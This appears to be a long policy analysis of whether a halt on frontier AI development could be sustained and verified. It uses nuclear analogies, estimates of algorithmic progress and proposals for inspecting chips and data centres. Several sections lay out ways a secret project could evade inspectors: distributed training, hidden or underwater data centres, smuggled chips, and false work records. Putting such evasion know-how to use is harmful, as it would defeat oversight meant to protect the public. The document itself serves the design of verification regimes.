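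The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the same audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. The agency had a plan for the risk that Fogbank would be hard to make, but failed to carry it out. The criticism is fair but compatible with the official explanation. The skill had been lost, and a better-run agency would have started recovering it sooner.

Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, offers evidence for both sides of the argument about whether a technology can be uninvented. The United States forgot how to make it within about twenty years, despite having the world's largest nuclear budget, then relearned the process for a tiny fraction of that budget. After a complete halt, a country would have to recover many such skills at once, with fewer experienced people to help, but a determined government would probably succeed.

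The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 has not led to the accidental uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought possible. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories began training a new generation of designers on simulations and on test data from the 1950s and 1960s. Unlike their predecessors, these designers cannot test the weapons, so even a change of glue in an old one can worry them.

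### Taking apart more than the skill

Forgetting is only one part of giving up a technology. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a country's nuclear weapons complex as a large socio-technical system of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings (shared beliefs about what the weapons are for). People have to keep this system going by funding it, recruiting staff and persuading politicians. To be hard to reverse, disarmament would have to dismantle the whole system.

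Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In a weak decline, a country stops making or using the technology but keeps everything else, so it can easily start again. In a strong decline, the factories have gone, the experts have died or moved on, and the law may forbid parts of the work. Ritchie accepts that even then, a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. Disarmament can only reduce its capacity and desire to do so.

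Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers chose other careers, and expertise was lost. Critics called this "erosion by design" and warned that it would end in unilateral disarmament. But the government still wanted the weapons and acted to reverse the decline before it went too far. Such a decline continues only as long as the people in charge allow it. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no long-established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

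People's beliefs about a technology may matter more than their skill in building it. Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* argues that people can abandon a bad idea without forgetting it. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to dig harbours with hydrogen bombs, and anyone can still read about the plan, but nobody carries it out. The comparison is somewhat weak, because ships do not need harbours dug that way. Chemical weapons, which Ritchie mentions, are a closer comparison. Some governments have wanted them and a few have used them, but most states now consider them shameful and do without them.

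In Ritchie's terms, most proposals for halting AI would produce only a weak decline. Companies would stop training frontier models but keep their chips and their engineers, who would go on improving smaller models and running the existing ones. Nuclear power poses a similar problem, because a country with reactors has people who know how to handle plutonium or uranium, so it can rearm more easily than a country without reactors. The overlap is much greater in AI, where the same people use nearly the same software for small models as for large ones. To bring about a strong decline, governments would have to suppress most AI research for a generation, which is far more than most advocates of a halt are asking for.

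### Whether AI skills would fade

Only fifty to seventy Americans could design a modern nuclear weapon, whereas AI has at least thousands of capable researchers, according to an estimate by Scher and colleagues. Only a fraction of them could lead a frontier training run, and nobody has a reliable count of those who could, but a team does not have to be very big. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, so keeping foreign researchers out of American laboratories would not have stopped them from learning how to do the work.

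When experienced people do move, a new company can catch up quickly. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven others, several of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It released its first model that November, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 was competing with the best models. But xAI also had more than 100,000 chips by then, and its founders would have achieved little without them. Britain, by comparison, needed five years to build an atomic bomb, even with Los Alamos veterans.

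Beginners in AI can also learn from their mistakes much faster than bomb designers could, provided they have chips to practise on. A nuclear test was expensive, lasted an instant and destroyed any instrument close enough to record the details. An engineer training a model can watch its errors fall from minute to minute, stop the run, change something and start again. A small experiment may take an hour, and a laboratory can run thousands of them.

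Very large training runs fail in ways that small experiments do not, and few people have ever been in charge of one. When Meta trained a model called OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022, its engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months as machines failed or the training became unstable. They learned when to intervene by doing it, much as the weapons designers had, but they also kept a logbook, which Meta published.

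The sociologist Harry Collins, whose work Ritchie draws on, distinguishes knowledge that nobody could write down from knowledge that people have not written down because they were busy or wanted to keep it secret. Much AI know-how seems to be of the second kind, because the work is done on computers, which routinely keep old versions of the code and records of failed experiments. A training run could depend on a quirk in how somebody once filtered the data, for example, much as Fogbank depended on an impurity. The old code would probably still contain the quirk, even if nobody knew it mattered.

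Nobody has measured how fast these skills decay. A large company would probably lose little of its ability during a halt of a few years, especially if its staff kept working on smaller models. Even after twenty years, a new team with the old code and plenty of chips might need only months or a few years to catch up. That is a guess, but the timelines of past nuclear programs give no reason to expect much longer, since they include the years countries spent producing uranium and plutonium.

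### Know-how stored in a model

MacKenzie and Spinardi could assume that skill is held by people and can be lost when they retire. If an AI model can do research, that skill is also stored in its weights, and a copy of them will be as capable in fifty years as it is today.

In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research. Agents had to write the code for 20 recent papers and repeat the experiments without seeing the original code. The best agent scored 21%. On a smaller set of three papers, researchers with or studying for doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours, and the best model tested on that set scored 27%. The model was ahead in the first hours, but its score then levelled off while the researchers' kept rising. In another test that year, from a team at Meta, agents had to repeat known improvements in the training of a small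 language model, and they struggled even with detailed hints.

Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. Anthropic's staff credited AI with much of their faster progress in 2026, but they work for a company that sells it, and they had experts who could correct the models. A group that had lost its experts would be in a weaker position. Even so, it could ask an AI model for instructions and then ask follow-up questions, which Khariton's team could not do.

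A model learns mostly from what people wrote down, so it can't supply a trick that no document or log contains. Its training data also ends at a fixed date, so after a long halt it might contain little information about the chips then in use. But if a developer trains a model on in-house code and experimental records, the weights will also hold some of the developer's private know-how, and anyone who steals them will get part of the staff's experience.

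If a halt left existing AI in service, people could keep using a capable model for programming and study, and would keep learning from it much of what they needed to build the next one. A government that wanted this know-how to fade would have to withdraw such models too, and it has no good way to withdraw open-weight ones.

### Keeping people from using what they know

Governments and employers have long tried to control what experts do with their knowledge. They have most success when the expert takes documents. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before he left in 2016, and Uber soon bought his new company. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled by giving it shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, but President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of his sentence.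 In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was secretly involved with Chinese start-ups. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

An expert who leaves with only their know-how is much harder to stop. Liang Mong-song, a leading engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and joined its rival Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts eventually barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By that time Samsung had caught up. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and led its move to more advanced chips. The court order was enforceable, but it came years too late and applied only to Samsung.

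Non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from joining a rival for a set time, can take effect sooner. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff in Britain idle on full pay for up to a year. A year is long enough for many specific secrets in this field to become outdated, but the person's general skill remains. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, has refused to enforce such clauses since the nineteenth century. Many economists think this freedom to change jobs helped build the state's technology industry, so California would be giving up a lot if it changed the rule.

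Secrecy tends to fail once many people know the outline of a secret. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the attempt drew attention to the article and partly confirmed its guesses. A student working for a civil liberties group then found a detailed report on bomb design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government lost the case. Secrecy can still protect the details needed to turn a design into a working product, and frontier AI laboratories now publish far fewer of these than they used to.

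In 1946 the Allies occupying Germany banned research there in several whole fields, including applied nuclear physics and rocketry, and made laboratories report on their work. West Germany did not start building reactors until the restrictions ended in 1955. It then developed a large nuclear industry within about two decades, so the ban had delayed the work without destroying the ability to do it. The Allies had meanwhile recruited many of the German rocket engineers for their own programmes. A ban in one country is of limited use if other governments want to hire the people it puts out of work.

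Governments that track experts or stop them from travelling can seriously harm innocent people, and the policy may backfire. Qian Xuesen helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist, took away his security clearance and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They sent him to China in 1955, and he became the leading figure in its missile programme. His knowledge was still useful, and his treatment in America had given him good reason to help.

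The China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to fight economic espionage, repeated some of these mistakes. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over alleged failures to disclose links with China, then dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it had put researchers of Chinese origin under suspicion. In a survey of such researchers in the United States, about six in ten had thought about leaving. China has also put pressure on its own experts. In 2025, the press reported that some DeepSeek employees had had to hand in their passports.

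These measures restrict people for what they know rather than for anything they have done. The freedom to change jobs, leave a country and discuss one's work is valuable to everybody, and a government could easily use a register of AI researchers against critics or foreigners. The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would face the same objection. Advocates can reply that states already restrict people who work with nuclear secrets, but those people agreed to the restrictions when they took the job, and most AI researchers never agreed to any such restrictions.

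Paying experts to do other work is a gentler approach. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists, including staff of its secret biological programme, were suddenly poor. Western governments feared that Iran, Libya or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a science centre in Moscow, which opened in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Ukraine had a similar centre.

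The feared exodus never came, according to Carrigan, although many scientists moved to the West. The grants may not deserve the credit, since she also reports that the programmes for re-employing weapons scientists had made slow progress after 15 years. In 2007 congressional auditors found that more than half the scientists paid under one American scheme had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Better evidence for the grants comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing. Their answers to an interviewer may not predict what they would have done, but they suggest that modest sums reduced scientists' willingness to work in such countries.

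The grants may also have been aimed at the wrong people. Carrigan found that countries with successful nuclear programmes almost never hired foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often officially to study nuclear energy, and then brought them home. While Western officials watched for Russians leaving, Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Dennis describes an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who taught Iranians about fast-acting detonators.

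A similar scheme for AI would be expensive. The Moscow centre could attract people with small grants because their salaries had collapsed, whereas leading AI researchers earn millions of dollars a year. If every company had to stop, those salaries would presumably fall and a grant would look more attractive, but secret projects would then offer researchers the most money.

AI safety research is the most obvious alternative work for a halted project's staff, and Anthropic has already moved some of its capabilities staff into it. People from the halted project would probably take that job more willingly than one in an unrelated field, and the research is badly needed. But it would also keep them in practice with large models, so they could return to their old work within weeks.

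## Published methods and the falling cost of rebuilding a model

A team that has never employed anyone from the halted project can still read what the field has published. DeepSeek built its V3 model largely on other people's ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 methods behind the model's pretraining, only five of which DeepSeek developed. That count may overstate DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

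Published methods for training models more efficiently let anyone who reads them build a model equivalent to the halted one with fewer chips. A halt enforced by controlling chips therefore lasts only until the number needed is small enough to hide.

### How the chip requirement falls

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes *C*<sub>0</sub> FLOP on the day a halt begins, and that better methods divide this requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement is:

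*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

Dividing this by the amount of calculation that one chip can do in the time available gives the number of chips:

*N*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) / (chip speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since it spends part of its time waiting for data.

As an illustration, let *C*<sub>0</sub> be 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and let training take one year. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> at 40% utilisation. The developer therefore needs about 40,000 chips at the start, which would draw some 50 megawatts and be hard to hide. Sixteen chips fit in two servers and are roughly the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored data centres, so sixteen is a reasonable endpoint for this example.

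| Yearly gain (*g*) | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,000 | 4,400 | 1,500 | 7.1 years |
| 6 | 6,600 | 1,100 | 180 | 4.4 years |
| 16 | 2,500 | 150 | 10 | 2.8 years |

The result depends much more on *g* than on the starting point. If the model needed ten times as much compute, the halt would last about two years longer at *g* = 3 but only ten months longer at *g* = 16. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to 8 would extend the halt by less than eight months even at the slowest rate, and would give inspectors many more owners to deal with.

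The chips do not all have to be in one place. Engineers are getting better at distributed training, which splits a training run between separate sites. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on it. Someone who could combine forty clusters of 16 chips would have 640, which at *g* = 3 would be enough after less than four years. However, the formula ignores memory. A small cluster may be fast enough to train a large model within the year but have too little memory to hold it, so Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well.

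Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a dollar buys more computation each year, which makes a hidden cluster cheaper while better methods make it smaller. Barnett cites an estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so better methods have had a much larger effect.

### Where the rates come from

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, produced the figure of 3 in 2024. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The figure leaves out gains from post-training.

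The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability follows this equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation used the same methods and differed only in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the best models of their day, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. This factor is very sensitive to *k*. Using the *k* from each generation separately gave factors of 5, 4 and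 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took a more direct approach with models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, he tracked the least training compute that had been enough to reach it. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was nearly 60-fold. But the individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Newer models may also score better because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they use more compute to answer each question. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

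Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can cheaply repeat what somebody has already done at great expense. This measure is more relevant to a halt, because governments would be worried about somebody rebuilding a known model. However, catch-up is fast partly because followers can learn from the leader's model through distillation. If the halt withdrew the leading models, followers would lose some of that help, and the rate would probably be closer to the lower estimates.

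Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these figures and offers a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, though its author says he might give a different answer on another day. Lower figures have some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess by Amodei of about 4, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling prices of open models.

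### Research under a halt

All of these estimates cover years when developers were rapidly increasing their compute. A halt would interrupt that growth, and nobody knows how far *g* would fall as a result.

Barnett's 2025 study suggests that limits on compute would not greatly reduce progress in pretraining methods. He identified 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the compute used in its experiments and record the combined speed of the chips. Capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. A limit of eight H100s would have had much the same effect.

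The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is on the list. Its inventors ran their experiments in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. One H100 could repeat all those experiments in little more than a day at the speed assumed in the worked example. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation, although some required brief tests on many chips. Most of the nine were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so they could be tested without training a whole model.

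Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the papers, so he missed failed attempts and most of the later work to check whether a method still helps in a very large model. Researchers under a cap would also use their compute more carefully, which would make the cap less effective than his figures imply. But among new methods that needed significant computation to find, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the number of chips used follows its own trend to 2028, the typical new method will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap below that level could slow research considerably.

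Counting innovations also gives each one the same weight, although a few have mattered far more than the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without certain improvements, and used other researchers' estimates for some they could not test. At small scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 scales, measured logarithmically, to two changes: the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both save a larger share of compute as training runs get bigger.

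The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold. Epoch AI points out that the largest run used only about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and that the conclusion about 2023 depends on extending the trend to 100,000 times more compute.

Barnett and Gundlach's team could both be right. The transformer's inventors found it with eight chips, but other developers got most of the benefit later, when they trained much larger models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives another example. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019, and became important only once models had outgrown the memory of their chips. In a small test by Josephson's team, three improvements that do help small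 models reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of 3.5, while he credits the transformer with a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. A secret laboratory with 16 chips could not run one at a useful speed, though its staff could read about the result if somebody published it.

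If methods save less in smaller runs, the table is too pessimistic about the later years of a halt. Methods that work best in huge runs could help cut a run from 40,000 chips to 4,000. The last step, from 160 chips to 16, would need methods that still save a lot when the run is already small, and Gundlach's team found far fewer of those. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. It also suggests that a long shortage of compute could lead researchers to concentrate on small training runs, as many universities already do. They might then find savings that well-supplied companies had no reason to look for.

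Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect progress to compute more directly. In their model, algorithmic efficiency (*A*) improves according to the compute available for experiments (*E*), while new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

As long as experimental compute grows at a steady percentage rate, so does efficiency. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's own forecasts, in which spending growth slows from about 2028, the projected date for AI to reach month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033.

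Freezing experimental compute entirely changes the worked example considerably. Suppose that *β* is 1, so that doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, and that efficiency is growing at a rate of threefold a year when the freeze begins. After ten years, efficiency would have risen only twelvefold, and the developer would still need about 3,300 chips. If *β* were 0.5, so that the same increase in research raised efficiency much more, the developer would need about 900. If efficiency had instead kept growing at a constant *g* of 3, a single chip would have been enough by then.

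These calculations assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out an explosion of progress from AI systems improving software without more chips. They checked one part of the model and found that time horizons rise fairly steadily with training compute in two families of AI models. They don't consider this evidence decisive, and it shows how compute affects a finished AI model rather than how it affects research.

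A ban on frontier training would not freeze experimental compute, since companies could use the idle chips for smaller experiments. They could also work on their training data. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress has come from better data, and notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. But a secret project would find data harder to copy than a published method, unless somebody released the data too.

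For these reasons, if a halt restricts only large training runs, *g* will probably stay near its recent range for some years. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Rules for human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves, since a modest number of chips might then be enough to run both the experiments and the AI systems conducting them.

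### How quickly others catch up

The fall in required compute is easiest to see with a fixed target. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, set off the modern boom in neural networks in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less training compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the same research as showing that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than any of the rates in the table.

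The cost of training language models has fallen faster. The programmer Andrej Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 he reported training an equally capable model for about $73, in three hours on eight H100s. The cost fell roughly 2.5-fold a year, partly because of better chips.

The price of using a model has fallen faster still. Answers at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, became more than 280 times cheaper between late 2022 and late 2024. This doesn't help anyone rebuild a model, but if much of the fall reflects more efficient software, someone with a stolen copy can now get far more work out of a few chips.

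The computing needed to train a model near the frontier can drop within months. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, after a final training run that took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. That December, DeepSeek released V3, which was at least as good on most tests. Its final run took 2.79 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. Spread over a year, Meta's run would have occupied about 3,500 chips and DeepSeek's about 320, or 40 servers. Neither figure includes earlier experiments, and Meta had chosen a simple design, so better methods may not explain the whole difference.

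DeepSeek also published V3's weights, so nobody else had to rebuild it. The time that open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a second measure of how long a halt could last. In late 2024, Epoch AI put that lag at about a year. In October 2025, using a broader index of capability, it estimated an average of about three months. The methods differ too much for these estimates to show that the gap had narrowed, and open models may do better in tests than in ordinary use.

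If one company or one country halts, this lag matters more than the number of chips needed to train a model in secret. Developers elsewhere would carry on, and one of them might publish an equivalent model within about a year, or somewhat later without a leader to imitate. If everyone obeyed a worldwide halt, no new frontier models would appear for download, and the slower decline in the table would be the main threat.

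### Overhang

The overhang, or capability stored up during a pause, could be large. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If chip supply grew at that pace during a two-year pause and *g* were 3, the next training run could use 17 times as much compute as the last one before the pause, and use it nine times as efficiently. The combined effect would be equivalent to using about 150 times as much compute.

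Critics argue that an overhang could make a pause do more harm than good. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner would probably make the transition slower and safer, because there would be less of a compute overhang. Nora Belrose argued similarly that year in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. When progress is continuous, developers reach each level of capability in turn and can correct its problems before reaching the next. After a pause, they might skip several levels in one training run. Safety researchers would then have no chance to study the intermediate models, and governments and the public would have no time to get used to them. The pause would also have reduced the leading developer's lead, so several companies might make the jump at about the same time.

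AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* replies that a jump happens only if the limit on training ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can catch up with where they would otherwise have been.

There are good reasons to doubt that they could catch up completely. Companies learn to manage a very large training run by first managing a slightly smaller one. They also pay for chips with revenue from better models and with money from investors who expect further progress. A long pause would reduce both, so companies would have fewer new chips when it ended. Researchers would also lack the help of the AI models that the pause had kept anyone from building. AI Impacts concludes that the outcome would fall somewhere between full catch-up and progress resuming at its old pace, and doubts that history offers a good comparison.

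The effect of a halt probably depends on what else stops. The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. On that estimate, the company would make up nearly all the lost time, because its chips, staff and experiments all kept working. A pause of several years that also limited chip production and research would let much less capability build up during the pause, but it would be far harder to negotiate and enforce.

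Governments have more control over how a pause ends. They can raise the limit on training in steps and test the models at each one, so that developers still pass through the intermediate levels. This works only if the end is orderly. If a court struck the policy down, or a government abandoned it because a rival's progress alarmed it, the stored capability would become available all at once. A halt with no end date has the same weakness, and the longer it lasts, the more a government could gain by leaving it.

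## Checking that AI development has stopped

The more a government could gain by breaking a halt, the more its rivals would want proof that it had kept to the terms. Their inspectors would have to confirm three claims:

- The chips that the country has declared are switched off or doing only permitted work.
- The country is not using any chips that it has not declared.
- Nobody there is doing forbidden research.

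These claims get harder to check as the list goes on. Inspectors know where the declared chips are and can examine them in person. Undeclared chips also take up space and use electricity, but inspectors have to find them first. Research may leave almost no physical trace, because researchers can often test a new method on a handful of chips.

### What declared chips are doing

The easiest check is confirming that a data centre is off. An inspector can watch a technician cut the power, then seal the switches and leave a camera running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort when other checks leave doubts.

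But most proposals would keep existing AI in service, so inspectors would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. Electricity use alone is a poor guide to which one is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this kind of measurement would probably be unreliable against a government trying to deceive inspectors, although temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like.

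Limiting the network connections between chips is more promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Suppose training a model with a trillion weights means exchanging two bytes per weight at every step. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, each exchange would take about four and a half hours, and a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. The same connection could carry written answers to several hundred thousand users at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This requires only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors do not need to see any code.

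Better methods of distributed training would weaken these limits. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a method that let groups of chips train small models while communicating 500 times less. If it worked equally well for the trillion-weight model, the 50 years would shrink to about five weeks. Each group could also train a smaller model by itself. Reinforcement learning also makes checking harder, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

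Inspectors could also ask the owner for a record of every job and re-run a random sample to see whether the results match. The sample could be small. If 1% of the recorded work is false and they re-run 300 pieces of equal size, the chance of missing every false piece is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work is still equivalent to the output of 1,000 chips. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheat could try to hide false work among them.

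The greater obstacle is secrecy. The sample may contain a company's trade secrets or a military's data, so both sides need to re-run it somewhere they trust not to leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Sometimes common sense may be enough to cast doubt on a claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

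Ideally, the chips would report where they are and what they are doing. A chip can prove its rough location by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds of the server's message cannot have come from more than 500 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. If the owner extracts the key, another device can answer while the chip is somewhere else.

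A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside the chip to check its work, inside a casing that destroys the processor if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In November 2025, however, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on on-chip controls. They expected another two to five years of work before such controls could withstand a government cheating in secret, and until then inspectors would need to be on site.

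### Finding undeclared chips

A secret project could use a tiny share of the world's computing power. The illustrative training run described earlier takes about 40,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the run would need about 0.2% of them. If methods became three times as efficient over the next year, it would need less than 0.07%. A register that covered 99% of these chips could still omit enough for many such projects.

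New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

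Chips that have already been sold are harder to find. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of them, but it had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Chinese owners held another 1.1 million, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with access to sales records should do much better. They would still miss some smuggled chips, because sales records are little help after a false buyer has passed the chips on. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably already been smuggled into China.

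The best way to look for the remaining chips depends on how many are in one place. The table below shows how useful Scher and colleagues think each method would be to foreign inspectors. Cluster sizes are in H100s or the equivalent in other chips.

| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
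| Site inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No | No |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

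Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment, substations and waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A thousand chips use about a megawatt, which is unremarkable for a factory. Even a larger site could be hidden in a building that already has a good reason to use a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

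*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that were under water or otherwise well hidden and secured. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model, and that nobody had seriously investigated how easy one would be to detect. Hiding a room in an ordinary data centre would be simpler. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, guards against this by comparing buildings with their design plans, and AI inspectors could do the same. They could also examine the records of companies that supply specialised parts for data centres.

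The table's entries on small clusters look optimistic. An inspection can confirm that 100 chips are in a particular building, but somebody has to suspect the building first. Whistleblowers can reveal a site regardless of its heat or size, but only if it has enough staff for one of them to object, and a cluster of 16 chips could have a single operator.

### Looking for forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 methods that might reveal banned research or make it less likely. For secret projects, it gives whistleblowers the highest priority. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, offers a model for rewarding them. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their tips, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a government project would also need a safe place to live, so the paper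 also proposes asylum for informants and their families. These offers may not reach people who work in isolation, or persuade those who believe in the project.

Inspectors could also interview researchers about what they have done since the ban began. The researcher's government might supervise the interview to prevent abuse, but its presence could make it dangerous for the researcher to answer honestly. Lie detectors would add little certainty, since scientists have not established that they screen people reliably. Searches of offices and computers may produce better evidence, because researchers usually need to keep records of their experiments.

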